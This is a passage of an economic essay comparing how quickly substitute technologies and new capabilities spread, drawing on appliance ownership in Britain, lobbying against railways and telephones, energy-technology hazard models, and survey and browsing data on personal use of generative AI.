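This evidence is weaker than the size of the sample suggests. The 14.4-month difference appears only when Veugelers and colleagues compare combinations within the same technical areas. Without that adjustment, similar combinations start no sooner than distant ones. The study also covers only combinations that at least 20 later patents reused, although correcting for this statistically gave much the same results. Most importantly, it measures how quickly inventors build on an idea, not how quickly people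 use a product. Thousands of people could be using a machine that inspires no further patents. The study can show at most that users take longer to learn when they have less to build on.

### When each kind should be fast

Someone offered one of the first home computers might have had the money and the space for it but no idea what to do with it. A neighbor's demonstration could have helped them decide in an evening whether to buy it. Better information would not have changed the decision much for a mill owner in 1910 with a sound water wheel, who already knew what an electric motor would do.

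A substitute should spread quickly when switching is easy and worthwhile and the old product soon wears out. A new capability should spread quickly when people can immediately see a use for it, try it cheaply, and use it without waiting for other products or other users. It also helps if they already own most of what it needs. For example, software that runs on people's existing computers or phones doesn't require the kind of purchase that held back many household products until their prices fell.

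Some delays affect substitutes and new capabilities alike. New chipmaking machines and DVD players both depended on complementary products that other firms had to make, and high launch prices slow both kinds of technology. So a new capability could easily spread more slowly than a ready substitute if its complements are missing, or much faster than a substitute that requires a new factory if it works on its own.

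A new capability seems to spread more slowly when measured from its launch than from when it reaches 10% of its market, because measuring from launch includes the years spent finding its first uses. Researchers who compare new capabilities with substitutes have not all measured from the same point.

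## What past technologies show about which kind spreads faster

Studies of past technologies disagree about whether substitutes spread quickly or slowly, and much of the disagreement comes from how researchers sorted the technologies. An ideal test would sort many technologies into substitutes and new capabilities by a rule fixed in advance, then measure how long each kind took to spread. Researchers have mostly made similar comparisons instead. Historians and marketing scholars have compared goods for entertainment with goods for housework, economists have compared technologies that had a close rival with those that had none, and energy researchers have compared products that fitted existing infrastructure with those that did not. The household studies suggest that substitutes spread slowly, whereas the energy studies suggest that they spread quickly.

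### Entertainment and housework

Bowden and Offer (1994), in *Household Appliances and the Use of Time*, compared the spread of electrical appliances in American and British homes from the 1920s onwards. They found that entertainment appliances spread faster than housework appliances, for several reasons. Entertainment appliances improved quickly and their cost fell. Both men and women used them, while housework appliances mostly served women. Housework appliances also did not shorten the working day at home until television arrived and began to take up much of people's time.

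In two marketing studies, goods people buy for fun took off sooner than goods that do work. *The International Takeoff of New Products* (Tellis, Stremersch and Yin, 2003) covered 137 product introductions in 16 European countries and found that entertainment goods took off four times faster than kitchen and laundry appliances. *The Global Takeoff of New Products* (Chandrasekaran and Tellis, 2008) followed 16 products in 31 countries and found a smaller gap, with goods for fun taking an average of seven years to take off and goods that do work taking twelve. The size of the gap depends on which products and countries a study includes.

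For these results to support the idea that substitutes spread slowly, goods for fun must be new capabilities and goods for work must be substitutes. That is true of the pair Hall chose, radio and the washing machine, but not of many other goods. A CD player is for fun, but it replaced the record player and played much the same music. A home freezer is for housework, but it let families keep fresh meat for months, which few could do before. Sorting these goods by what the buyer would have done otherwise would move several of them from one group to the other.

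The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to novelty. A washing machine needs plumbing and floor space, while a radio needs only a shelf and a socket. Everyone at home can enjoy a television, but a washing machine mainly helps whoever does the laundry, who may not control the money.

### Prices, taxes and who decided

Britain is a good place to separate these influences because it adopted some housework appliances quickly and others very late. *Labor-Saving Durables, Women's Labor-Force Participation, and Government Macroeconomic Policy* (Scott and Pavlisa, 2025) gives the share of households that owned each appliance in 1959.

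| Country | Vacuum cleaner | Washing machine | Refrigerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 70.5% | 29.3% | 14.6% |
| United States | 73% | 93% | 98% |
| Australia | 71% | 39% | 75% |
| Denmark | 69% | 9% | 23% |

All three appliances did housework, and the vacuum cleaner and the washing machine both replaced hand labour. The vacuum cleaner was still almost as common in Britain as in America, so doing an old chore does not by itself explain why a product spread slowly there. The vacuum cleaner was also the cheapest of the three.

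Income does not explain the gap either. Britain and Australia had nearly the same output per head in 1960, but an Australian household was five times as likely to own a refrigerator. Australia's hotter summers may explain part of that. Denmark's figure for washing machines was low because blocks of flats in Danish towns usually had a shared laundry, so many tenants already had a good way to wash their clothes.

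Scott and Pavlisa blame Britain's delay mostly on high prices and the government that raised them. In 1959 the cheapest typical washing machine cost £120, about nine weeks' wages for a male manual worker, and credit rules often required a deposit of half the price. From April 1951 to April 1958, purchase tax added at least 50% to the wholesale price of most household durables. Successive governments used the tax and the credit rules to hold down demand and protect the pound's exchange rate, and changed them often and without warning. In 1957 the tax on a British car was equivalent to a retail sales tax of about 50%, compared with 6% in Germany, 7% in Italy and 24% in France.

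The tax can explain why Britain lagged behind America in washing machines, but not why television spread faster than washing machines within Britain, since the same restrictions hit sales of both.

Value added tax replaced purchase tax in April 1973 and ranged from 8% to 25% of the retail price for the rest of the decade. Equal pay laws, phased in between 1970 and 1975, raised women's earnings over the same years. The share of British households with a refrigerator rose from 60% in 1969 to 96% in 1981. Washing machines spread more slowly, and Scott and Pavlisa think this was partly because a household without one could use a laundrette, while a household without a refrigerator had no comparable option.

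That comparison is some of the better evidence that a good alternative slows a new product, because both machines belong in the kitchen, did housework and faced the same taxes. But space probably mattered too. In 1980, 19% of private tenants had used a laundry in the previous two weeks, against 7% to 8% of other households, and private tenants typically had smaller homes. The order was also reversed in 1959, when twice as many households owned a washing machine as a refrigerator. Grocers and dairies then delivered food to people's doors, which made a refrigerator easier to do without.

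Appliance ownership was more closely tied to the wife's earnings than the husband's, which may reflect who in the household decided what to buy. Scott and Pavlisa used a 1953 survey of about 2,100 income units, meaning single adults or groups who pooled their money. Only 10% owned a washing machine and 8% a refrigerator. Every extra £10 the wife earned was associated with a 0.19 percentage point higher chance of owning a washing machine, compared with 0.08 points for every extra £10 the husband earned. For refrigerators, the figures were 0.13 and 0.06.

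A pound of the wife's income therefore counted about twice as much. That could be because earning money gave her more say over spending, or because working outside the home left her less time for the washing. The survey cannot separate the two explanations. A more direct measure of her influence, her earnings divided by her husband's, had no significant relationship with ownership, but many incomes were missing, so that test used a smaller sample.

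### A model of lobbying

Comin and Hobijn began with a model of when an old industry could delay a new technology by lobbying. They then studied 20 technologies in steel, textiles, transport, communications and computing. They count 12 as having a close predecessor, including the telephone, the car and the steamship, and seven as having none, including the telegraph and the personal computer. They count rail freight as having a close predecessor only in countries that had canals.

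The model has three periods and three parties: the maker of an old technology, the maker of a new one, and a legislature. In the first period, only the old technology exists, and its maker can offer the legislature money to pass a regulation that will raise the new technology's costs when it arrives in the second period. By the third period, the new technology has become cheap enough to outcompete the old one even with the regulation, so lobbying can only delay it.

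Suppose the new technology yields d times as much output as the old one from the same input. Each unit of the input costs a to make, and the regulation adds τ to that cost for the new technology only. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to the amount of input. The new technology spreads at once, whatever the legislature does, if

d × (a / (a + τ))^α ≥ 1

If the regulation raises the cost by 50% and α is 0.5, the second term is about 0.82, so d must be at least 1.22. A technology that yields 50% more output than its predecessor would still spread, but one that yields 10% more might not.

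Whether the old maker can afford to hold it back depends on what the legislature would lose by helping. The regulation passes only if the old maker's profit from one more period in the market covers that loss:

profit ≥ 2b(1 − β) + S

Here b is the value of a period in office, β is the chance of staying in office after passing an unpopular regulation, and S is the cost of getting the regulation past courts and other institutions. Suppose b is 10 and S is 3. A secure dictator has a β of 1 and will sell the regulation for 3, while an elected government with a β of 0.6 would want 11. An old industry with a profit of 8 at stake could buy protection from the dictator but not from the elected government.

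The model therefore predicts that a new technology will be delayed only where it has a close predecessor and the legislature is cheap to persuade, not that substitutes are slow in general. When the old technology has many small producers, they also lack the profits to pay for protection, so a substitute should face less opposition.

### Railways with and without canals

The spread of railways in the nineteenth century illustrates the model well, because railways had a close predecessor in some countries and none in others. In northern China, boats carried coal from the mines to the harbours, and officials profited from the rice that the empire collected as tax and shipped by canal. Railways would have been only a moderate improvement, and boat owners and officials fought them. According to accounts cited by Comin and Hobijn, opponents blew up bridges, and the authorities refused permits or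 granted them only for poor terrain, and required builders to use Chinese materials and parts.

By the end of the century, China had 829 kilometres of railway. Japan had reached that length ten years earlier, Portugal 37 years earlier and Spain 45 years earlier. Spain had 13 times as much track as China in a country about one-nineteenth the size, so its network was roughly 250 times as dense. Spain and Portugal were about as autocratic as China for much of the period, and Japan was more autocratic at the start. But none of the three had rivers that could carry freight, so they had no boat owners to object. Their governments helped railway builders instead. Spain let them import equipment free of duty and buy land on favourable terms, and Japan exempted railway land from tax and guaranteed some companies a return of 8%.

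Comin and Hobijn complete the comparison with Belgium. It had canals, as China did, but it was one of the most democratic countries in Europe by 1850 and kept building railways quickly.

The evidence for the mechanism is fairly good, since historians recorded the opponents, their motives and their actions. The evidence for the size of its effect is weaker, because generous support in Spain, Portugal and Japan could account for much of the gap on its own, and China differed from all three in many other ways. Comin and Hobijn count kilometres of track because that is all the records allow, and the 23 countries in their statistical analysis do not include China.

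Telephones in Japan are a similar case that falls within the data. By the early 1930s, Japan had caught up with France in telephones per head. A military government then took control, and domestic manufacturers, who had mastered telegraph equipment but were still behind on telephones, lobbied successfully for limits on foreign investment. Telegram use in France had been falling since about 1920, but in Japan it did not fall during the 1930s. The gap in telephones reopened and lasted until 1960. War and defeat must have contributed, since the regime lasted until 1945.

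### What the regression compares

To go beyond single cases, Comin and Hobijn combined their data in one regression with 2,452 observations, each a five-year average for one technology in one country. In words, it is:

use of a technology = average use of that technology in that period + effects of income, schooling and electricity + effects of institutions + extra effects of institutions if the technology has a close predecessor

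A military regime lowered the use of a technology by 1.00 more if the technology had a close predecessor, making it a substitute, than if it did not. Each point on a ten-point scale of democracy raised the use of substitutes by 0.13 more than that of other technologies, and more effective courts also helped substitutes more. All these differences are statistically significant. For substitutes whose use is measured in logarithms, the total effect of a military regime is −0.71, which means about half the use that one would otherwise expect.

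Comin and Hobijn's regression shows that a country's institutions make more difference to substitutes than to other technologies, but it cannot show that substitutes spread more slowly. Its first term, a set of technology-specific dummy variables, removes the average use of each technology in each period. The regression therefore compares mobile phones in Portugal with mobile phones elsewhere, and never with personal computers. If every substitute took 40 years to spread in every country and every new capability took ten, the dummies would absorb the whole difference, and the estimated extra effects of institutions would be the same as if both kinds had taken ten years.

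Even that finding does not fully fit the model, which implies that democracy should not matter for technologies without a predecessor. In the regression, each point of democracy goes with 0.11 less use of them, a statistically significant result. For substitutes, the extra 0.13 brings the combined effect to 0.02, which is close to zero. So the data do not show democracies adopting substitutes much more readily. Most of the difference between the two groups comes from democracies' lower use of technologies without a predecessor, which the model does not explain.

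"Weak institutions" is also only a rough summary of what slows substitutes. In the regression, substitutes spread more slowly where legislatures had more autonomy, measured partly by their power to override a veto. Such autonomy would usually count as a strength. Comin and Hobijn expected this result, because lobbyists can more easily influence legislators who answer to nobody above them.

They ran many variations, including one that counts only predecessors whose producers needed large fixed investments and so had profits to defend. This moves radio and television into the group without a serious rival, which avoids the difficulty of classifying them. The results hold. Another variation allows each country its own general level of use for each of the two kinds of technology. The extra effects of military rule and democracy then fall by about half and are no longer statistically significant,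 while the effect of legislative autonomy remains. Military regimes make up only about 2% of the country data, because nearly all the countries in the sample are rich democracies.

### Energy technologies that fitted in

Bento and Wilson found the opposite, that ready substitutes finish their early phase sooner, by 14 years on average. Most of that gap comes from stationary steam engines, which needed 85 years to reach 2.5% of their potential market. Without them, the average for the technologies that were not ready falls from 31 years to about 20. Even with steam engines included, the difference is statistically significant only at the 20% level, so chance alone could produce a gap that large nearly one time in five.

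Bento, Wilson and Anadon (2018), in *Time to get ready*, went back to 15 of the 16 technologies with a more demanding method. They used a hazard model, which doctors also use to study survival. The hazard is the chance that a technology still in its early phase will leave it in the coming year:

hazard = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

The baseline h₀(t) depends only on the time since launch. The x terms are the technology's characteristics, such as its price, size and launch year. One of them is 1 for a substitute and 0 for anything else, so being a substitute multiplies the hazard by exp(β). In the main model, β is 1.453, so the multiplier is 4.3. If an ordinary technology had a 5% chance of leaving its early phase in a given year, an otherwise identical substitute would have a roughly 21% chance.

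The multiplier varies a lot between versions of the model. It is 1.7 when the model leaves out price, size and launch year, and 2.1 when the early phase ends at 10% of all units ever installed. The model also assumes that each multiplier stays constant over time, and several variables fail a test of that assumption. For this reason, Bento and colleagues rely only on the signs of the coefficients, which show that substitutes left the early phase sooner but don't reliably show how much sooner.

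The finding that substitutes spread faster is uncertain, because Bento and Wilson count only four of the 15 technologies as substitutes: compact fluorescent lamps, electric bicycles, nuclear power and wind power. In their published durations, those four took 20.75 years on average and the other 11 took 24. Without steam engines, the average for the others falls to 17.9 years, which makes the substitutes the slower group. The median is still lower for substitutes, at 17.5 years against 21 for the others with steam engines included. With only four substitutes, the result depends on which average is used.

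The comparison is also harder because the technologies date from different periods. All four substitutes entered regular production between 1954 and 1980, but only two of the other 11 did so after 1950. Those two were passenger jets, which finished their early phase in seven years, and mobile phones, which took 14. The four substitutes took between 13 and 35 years. Among technologies of the same era, those that Bento and colleagues do not count as substitutes were mostly faster.

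The hazard model adjusts for launch year and estimates that later technologies took longer to spread, other things being equal. That adjustment probably explains part of the rise in the multiplier from 1.7 to 4.3. If the model predicts slow spread for recent technologies, and all the substitutes are recent, then substitutes that spread at an ordinary speed will look fast for their launch year, which raises the estimated effect of being a substitute.

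Bento and Wilson also link the quick start of nuclear power and jet aircraft to unusual government support during the Second World War, when governments pushed the technology and bought the results with little regard to price.

### The same technologies in opposite columns

The two research groups disagree about what counts as a substitute, as well as about how substitutes behave. Five technologies appear in both samples.

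| Technology | Close predecessor, for Comin and Hobijn | Substitute, for Bento and colleagues | Years in the early phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamships | Yes, sailing ships | No | 19 |
| Steam railways | For freight, where there were canals; not for passengers | No | 21 |
| Cars | Yes, railways | No | 23 |
| Passenger aircraft | Yes, cars and railways | No | 7 |
| Mobile phones | Yes, fixed telephones | No | 14 |

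Four of the five technologies have opposite codes in the two samples, and the fifth has partly opposite codes. None of the technologies that Bento and colleagues call substitutes appears in the other sample, so the two samples share no clear example of a substitute.

Both groups had reasonable grounds for how they classified mobile phones. Comin and Hobijn compared performance within about 30 years of a technology's invention. They called the fixed telephone a close predecessor based on a 1993 survey in which mobile phone users put their productivity gain at 34%. Bento and colleagues asked whether a technology provided a new service, opened a new market or required new infrastructure. Mobile phones needed a network of masts, so they did not count as a substitute.

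A drawback of that second definition is that a technology can fail to be a substitute either because it does something new or because it needs something new. The car did an old job but needed new roads. A technology that did a new job using only equipment people already had would get the same code as the car, although the two might spread at very different speeds. The washing machine, which Hall used as the standard example of a product with a good predecessor, also isn't a substitute by Bento and colleagues' definition.

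Under the other group's codes, the difference between substitutes and other technologies depends largely on steam engines. Adding steamships, cars, passenger aircraft and mobile phones to the four substitutes gives eight technologies that average 18 years in their early phase, while the remaining technologies average 29. Without steam engines, the remaining six average 19, hardly different from the substitutes.

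### What else must change, and who can block it

Two other factors explain more of this evidence than novelty does. One is how much else has to change before the technology is useful. The other is whether people who would lose by it, or who object for other reasons, have the power to delay it. If these factors matter most, a technology should spread quickly when it works with what people already have and nobody can stop it, whether or not it replaces something.

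Equally novel technologies can still spread at different speeds. The ten generations of chipmaking equipment that Adner and Kapoor studied were all substitutes, and how fast each one spread depended heavily on whether its complements were ready. Rail freight was a substitute for boats in both Belgium and China, but only in China could boat owners stop it. Housewives in Britain and America had the same use for a refrigerator, but only in Britain was the Treasury trying to keep them from buying one.

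The Treasury had nothing against refrigerators, and no old industry paid it to act. That suggests widening Comin and Hobijn's question, since the people who delay a technology need not be its rivals. A husband who preferred to spend the money on a television could delay the purchase of a refrigerator in one household, as a purchase tax did across the whole country.

Cases where novelty varies and the obstacles stay the same are harder to find, but railways are a rough example. Rail freight was a substitute in Belgium, which had canals, and a new capability in Spain and Portugal, which did not. Nobody with power blocked it in any of the three countries. If a close predecessor slows a technology by making the gain small, Belgium should have built its railways more slowly than Spain and Portugal, but it was ahead of most of Europe. Belgium also industrialized early and had much more freight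 to carry, so this is only weak evidence against the novelty hypothesis.

Bento and colleagues expected early phases to be shorter in countries that adopted a technology later, since those countries could learn from the pioneers. Across 13 technologies, the main period of growth was faster in later regions for eight, but the early phase was shorter for only five. Later countries apparently still had to build their own institutions and skills, even though they knew how the technology worked. The countries that adopted last had the shortest early phases, and Bento and colleagues suggest this was partly because the makers of the older technology were weaker there and resisted less.

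Electric bicycles are the clearest exception. They could use existing roads and sockets and did the job of a bicycle with less effort, yet they took 35 years from first regular production to reach 2.5% of Chinese households. A product that needs nothing new around it and meets no serious opposition can still be too expensive or not good enough for most buyers. Fitting in with what exists and avoiding opposition may be necessary but not sufficient for a fast start.

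Knowing how fast a technology spread can also bias judgments of how much else had to change. Someone who knows that cars took 23 years to get through their early phase will readily list the roads and filling stations they needed, but may overlook the airports, trained pilots and air traffic control that jets needed, which mostly already existed. A stronger test would have researchers score each technology separately for novelty, need for complements and opposition, using only what people knew at its launch.

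Novelty may still matter in a narrower way. Danish tenants with a shared laundry and British households near a laundrette bought washing machines more slowly than others, as one would expect if buyers consider how much a product improves on what they already have. But the alternative that slowed them was both good and close at hand, unlike the carbon paper that personal copiers replaced.

If obstacles matter more than novelty, the speed at which a technology spreads can change abruptly when an obstacle is removed. After 1945, Japan gradually lifted its restrictions on importing technology. Telephones, cars and aircraft, all of which replaced something, then spread there very quickly. Fast economic growth must have helped. Even so, a forecast that extended Japan's telephone figures from the 1930s into the 1950s would have been badly wrong.

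## How individuals have taken up AI, and for what

Personal use of AI faces few of the obstacles that delayed telephones in Japan or refrigerators in Britain. A chatbot runs on a phone or computer the user already owns, it usually costs nothing to try, and neither a rival industry nor a finance ministry can easily stop people from opening a web page. If obstacles matter more than novelty, personal use should have spread quickly whether or not it replaced something. It did, but what it replaced is harder to determine.

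### How many people use it

The most useful American figures come from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), which surveyed more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 on whether they used generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The economists copied the wording of a government survey that had asked about computers since 1984, so that the answers would be comparable.

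The quarterly survey series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* shows that the share of respondents who used generative AI for any purpose rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the share who used it outside work rose from 36.0% to 54.8%, according to the companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*.

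Young people took up AI sooner. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used records of web browsing on American home computers from 2021 to 2024. By the end of 2024, 24.1% of the youngest group of households had visited ChatGPT at least once, against 10.6% of the oldest. The share was 20.3% among high-income households and 13.3% among low-income ones. These shares are well below the survey's, partly because they leave out phones and other chatbots.

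Blank and colleagues describe a widening divide, but whether it widened depends on the measure. The gap in ChatGPT use between young and old households grew from 7.8 to 13.5 percentage points in a year, while young households remained a little over twice as likely to have used it. Measured as a ratio, the divide between rich and poor narrowed slightly. When adoption follows an S-curve, the gap in percentage points usually widens in the middle, even if the slower group is only a few years behind. Since then, older users have begun to catch up. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 sent a larger share of ChatGPT messages in mid-2026 than a year earlier in almost every country, and that their share rose by more than 10 points in France and Czechia. Those figures cover only users who told OpenAI their age.

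More than a billion people use ChatGPT, or roughly one in eight worldwide. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that since July 2023 the number of weekly users has grown fastest in Africa and Asia, and in countries with lower levels of human development. This growth is relative to each region's starting point, so a country that goes from one user per hundred people to five grows faster than one that goes from 20 to 50. OpenAI also ranks countries by messages per person. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed the most in the second quarter of 2026, but a few heavy users can raise a country's rank even if few new people join.

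### Computers, the internet and the choice of a start date

Bick and colleagues compared generative AI with the personal computer and the internet by counting the years since each technology's first mass-market product. They started from the release of the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022. They chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT.

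Other starting dates are just as defensible. Bick and colleagues point out that three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. If the history of computers starts in 1977, the history of generative AI could start in 2020, when OpenAI opened its GPT-3 text model to outside developers.

| Technology | Start date | Years from start to survey | Share using it |
|---|---|---|---|
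| Personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | 3 | 20% |
| Personal computer | First popular home computers, 1977 | 7 | 20% |
| Internet | Commercial traffic, 1995 | 2 | 20% |
| Internet | Commercial traffic, 1995 | 7 | 60% |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 2 | 45% |
| Generative AI | GPT-3, 2020 | 4 | 45% |

The 45% comes from the version that Bick, Blandin and Deming published in 2026, which raised their first estimate of about 40%. AI was 25 points ahead of the internet at the same age if its start is dated to 2022, but about 9 points ahead if it is dated to 2020, because a straight line between the two internet figures gives 36% in the fourth year. AI is far ahead of the computer whichever dates are used.

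Almost all of generative AI's lead over the computer in adoption comes from use outside work. In the first version of the study, 34% of people used generative AI outside work two years after ChatGPT's release, while 5% used a computer at home in 1984. Adoption at work was about the same for the two technologies in that version.

Bick and colleagues suggest that cost is a likely reason AI spread faster than the personal computer and the internet. A family in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine, and a family in 1997 had to buy a modem and a subscription. A family in 2023 already had the phone, the computer and the connection. AI runs on equipment that people bought for earlier technologies, and it would probably have spread far more slowly if each user had needed to buy that equipment first.

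### Counting any use

The survey question, "Do you use Generative AI outside your job?", has a yes-or-no answer, so it measures whether people use AI but not how much. In late 2024, only 5.2% of people had used AI outside work on every day of the previous week, about the same as the share who used a home computer at all in 1984. The first figure counts daily use and the second counts any use, but a family that had paid for a computer probably used it more than once or twice.

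Later figures show the same gap between adoption and intensity of use. Nearly 90% of users say they use generative AI every week, but only about a quarter use it every day, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*. In May 2026, 62% of adults used it, so about 15% of adults were daily users.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan contrasts the finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI with an estimate that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Bick and colleagues have since raised that estimate to between 1% and 7%, which is still small. The equivalent at home was smaller, with ChatGPT taking up 0.40% of all browsing time on the home computers that Blank and colleagues studied in late 2024. But that share had nearly tripled in a year, while the share of households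 that had ever tried ChatGPT had less than doubled, so time spent on ChatGPT was growing faster than adoption.

The surveys may also miss some use. About a quarter of the people in the 2024 survey had never heard of generative AI, so they skipped the remaining questions and counted as non-users. Some of them may have used it without knowing, for example in a search page or a phone keyboard.

### An unusually fast start

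In the Bass model, with the typical values given earlier, a new household product takes 5.3 years to reach 36% of its eventual users. If every working-age American will eventually use AI outside work, such use reached that level about 1.7 years after ChatGPT's release.

AI adoption then climbed from 36% to 55% in 1.75 years, close to the model's 1.7 years, so only the beginning was unusual, probably because ChatGPT was free and in the news.

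This depends on what share of working-age Americans will ever use AI at home. If it is only 70%, the later rise was fast too, because the model would then predict that it takes 2.9 years.

### Web search

Chatbot uses fall into three groups, according to what the person would have done without the chatbot. They might have used another tool, such as a search engine. They might have gone to a person or a paid service, such as a tutor, an editor or an adviser. Or they might have done nothing.

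OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which continues the 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, separates messages into asking (seeking information), doing (requesting a piece of work) and expressing (sharing views or feelings without wanting anything back). Asking is the largest category outside work. Many of those messages presumably replace a web search, but others are questions that a pupil would otherwise have asked a teacher, or that nobody would otherwise have asked. Message records alone aren't enough to tell these apart.

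Browsing records help because they show what people stopped doing. Blank and colleagues measured how much each household's browsing in 2021 overlapped with what ChatGPT would later be able to do. Households with more overlap were more likely to start using it, so differences in overlap could serve as a proxy for differences in use. Comparing users with non-users directly could have been misleading, since losing a job might lead someone both to start using a chatbot and to visit more job sites.

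By this method, taking up ChatGPT cut the share of browsing time spent on search sites by 17.7 points and on news sites by 3.9. The search estimate is hard to believe. Google and Bing together took up only about 16% of browsing time in 2021, and the estimate's margin of error covers a range from about 2 to 33 points. The same method implies that total browsing time more than tripled, which could lower search's share even if people searched as much as before. If a household kept searching for 16 minutes while its total browsing grew from 100 minutes to 350, search's share would fall by 11 points.

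Blank and colleagues summarise other studies that give cleaner evidence. Padilla and colleagues found that people who took up chatbots made fewer Google searches for information but no fewer searches for a particular website. We would expect this if chatbots were replacing searches, because a chatbot can explain how mortgages work, but people still have to visit their bank's login page. Lyu and colleagues found that Wikipedia articles lost more readers after ChatGPT's release if they resembled what a chatbot would write.

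ChatGPT only partly replaces other websites. In the half hour around a visit to ChatGPT, Google's share of a household's browsing time was 16 percentage points higher than in similar households that never used ChatGPT. The households may have been checking ChatGPT's answers, or using both sites for the same task. But they visited Wikipedia unusually rarely in those half hours.

The link between overlap and uptake also favours the view that AI spread as a substitute. By the end of 2024, about 20% of the households whose earlier browsing overlapped most with what ChatGPT could do had tried it, compared with 12% of those with the least overlap. But browsing from 2021 doesn't include anything people could not do before ChatGPT, so this method could not have detected whether new capabilities drew people in.

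### Tutors, editors and advisers

It is much harder to show that AI has replaced people. Around ChatGPT sessions, households unusually often visited sites such as the school course platform Instructure, the flashcard site Quizlet, the paid homework-help service Chegg, and the writing assistants QuillBot and Grammarly. Students were evidently using ChatGPT for schoolwork, often alongside older software that served the same purpose. The records cannot show whether families had stopped using human tutors.

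Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions for free, is the best example of people being replaced by AI. Padilla and colleagues found that visits fell among people who took up chatbots. Two other teams found a similar decline in activity and concluded that users were taking their questions to ChatGPT. But volunteers lose no income when the questions stop, so we can infer little from this about paid experts.

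Help with medical bills is harder to classify. Users ask ChatGPT to spot overcharges and help them appeal when an insurer refuses to pay, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). Nearly two million messages a week concern health insurance. The chatbot replaces a paid service only for users who would otherwise have hired a professional to contest the bill. Others might have spent an afternoon on the phone with the insurer, or paid the bill.

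If AI does replace tutors and editors, they are poorly placed to delay it. They are numerous and mostly small, and in Comin and Hobijn's model an old industry of this kind lacks the profits to pay for protection. They also cannot control what a pupil does on a phone.

### Questions nobody would have answered

When people use AI for something they would not otherwise have done, there is no matching drop in another activity, so researchers have to infer this kind of use. Blank and colleagues found that taking up ChatGPT did not change how long people spent on productive sites, including ChatGPT itself. They estimate that ChatGPT made people 76% to 176% more efficient at online tasks such as studying, research and looking for work. Together, these results imply that people got about twice as much done, and some of the extra was presumably work they would have skipped. But the extra output was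 calculated with a model rather than observed, and the calculation relies on browsing estimates that are implausibly large.

Health questions seem the most promising place to look for AI acting as a new capability, since many people cannot reach a doctor when they want one. More than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide concern health care. Microsoft AI's *It's About Time* (2025) found that health was the most common topic among people using Microsoft's chatbot Copilot on phones throughout the first nine months of 2025. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Way and colleagues, 2026) sorted more than 500,000 conversations from January 2026 and found that nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions.

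Seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), and OpenAI presents this as a sign of unmet need. But that share is not far from what one would expect if people asked whenever a question occurred to them. A clinic that opens 40 hours a week is closed for 76% of the week, and for 64% of the waking hours of someone who sleeps eight hours a night.

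Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* reports that ChatGPT receives nearly 600,000 health messages a week from underserved rural communities and more than 580,000 from places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general or children's hospital. These figures are similarly hard to interpret without the number of people who live in these places. Among ten million residents, for instance, 580,000 messages a week would be about one per person every four months. Many people who live far from a hospital have a family doctor nearby, and anyone with a connection good enough for ChatGPT could have searched the web.

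Conversations about feelings are the closest these data come to companionship. Emotions and wellbeing make up 3.4% of Copilot's health questions in the morning and daytime, 4.3% in the evening and 5.2% at night, according to Microsoft AI's *Health Check*. The share of questions about symptoms also rises at night. These shares could rise without more people asking, because questions about insurance and appointments may drop off after dark. The time of a question also doesn't show whether the person would otherwise have called a friend or lain awake.

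Companion apps, which let users talk to an invented character, show up only slightly in the browsing records. Character.AI ranked 28th among the sites that were unusually common around ChatGPT sessions, at 0.14 points of browsing time. Those records stop in 2024 and leave out phones, where such conversations may well be more common. Even an exact count of companion users would not show whether the app replaced a friend, a television or nothing. What it replaced matters for the harm companions could do, as it does for health advice.

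Entertainment is another plausible new use. In a February 2024 Pew Research Center survey, which Blank and colleagues cite, 17% of American adults had used ChatGPT for entertainment and 17% to learn something new, compared with 12% for a task at work. Making pictures is a more recent new use. After OpenAI released a new image tool in April 2026, messages about images and other media rose to 7.8% of the worldwide total, and to more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. Few of these users would otherwise have hired an illustrator, though some would have used a stock photo or an editing program.

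### One chatbot, many uses

People find new uses for a chatbot gradually after signing up. Six months after joining, ChatGPT users sent 50% more messages a day than in their first weeks and had tried twice as many kinds of task, out of 53 that OpenAI tracks. Some of this may reflect new features rather than learning, since OpenAI studied people who joined from October 2025 onwards, and a new image tool became available during their first months.

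Each use of an AI product can therefore spread at a different rate from the product itself. Suppose that 60% of adults have a chatbot, and that half of those people use it in place of a search engine and 5% of them use it to check a medical bill. Then 30% of all adults use a chatbot in place of a search engine and 3% use one to check a medical bill, but a survey of who has a chatbot would show only the 60%. Similarly, vacuum cleaners and refrigerators used the same sockets in British kitchens but spread at very different speeds.

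New uses can also start faster when they share a product with existing ones. Someone who has a chatbot for homework can try it on a medical bill in a minute, at no extra cost. This removes much of the usual wait before a use takes off, but people still have to discover the use, and some uses may take years to become common even among daily users.

### Why speed does not settle it

Asking questions is the largest use of ChatGPT outside work, and the share of working-age Americans who use AI for personal purposes passed half in little more than three years. To the extent that those questions replace web searches, they are evidence against the hypothesis that substitutes spread slowly. Web search was already free, quick and familiar, so it should have been hard to replace.

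Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that people came for the new capabilities and then began using the chatbot for searches because it was already open. The adoption figures don't rule this out. A free chatbot on a phone that people already own should spread quickly whether it is a substitute or a new capability, because someone who tries it and dislikes it has lost only a few minutes and still has the search engine.

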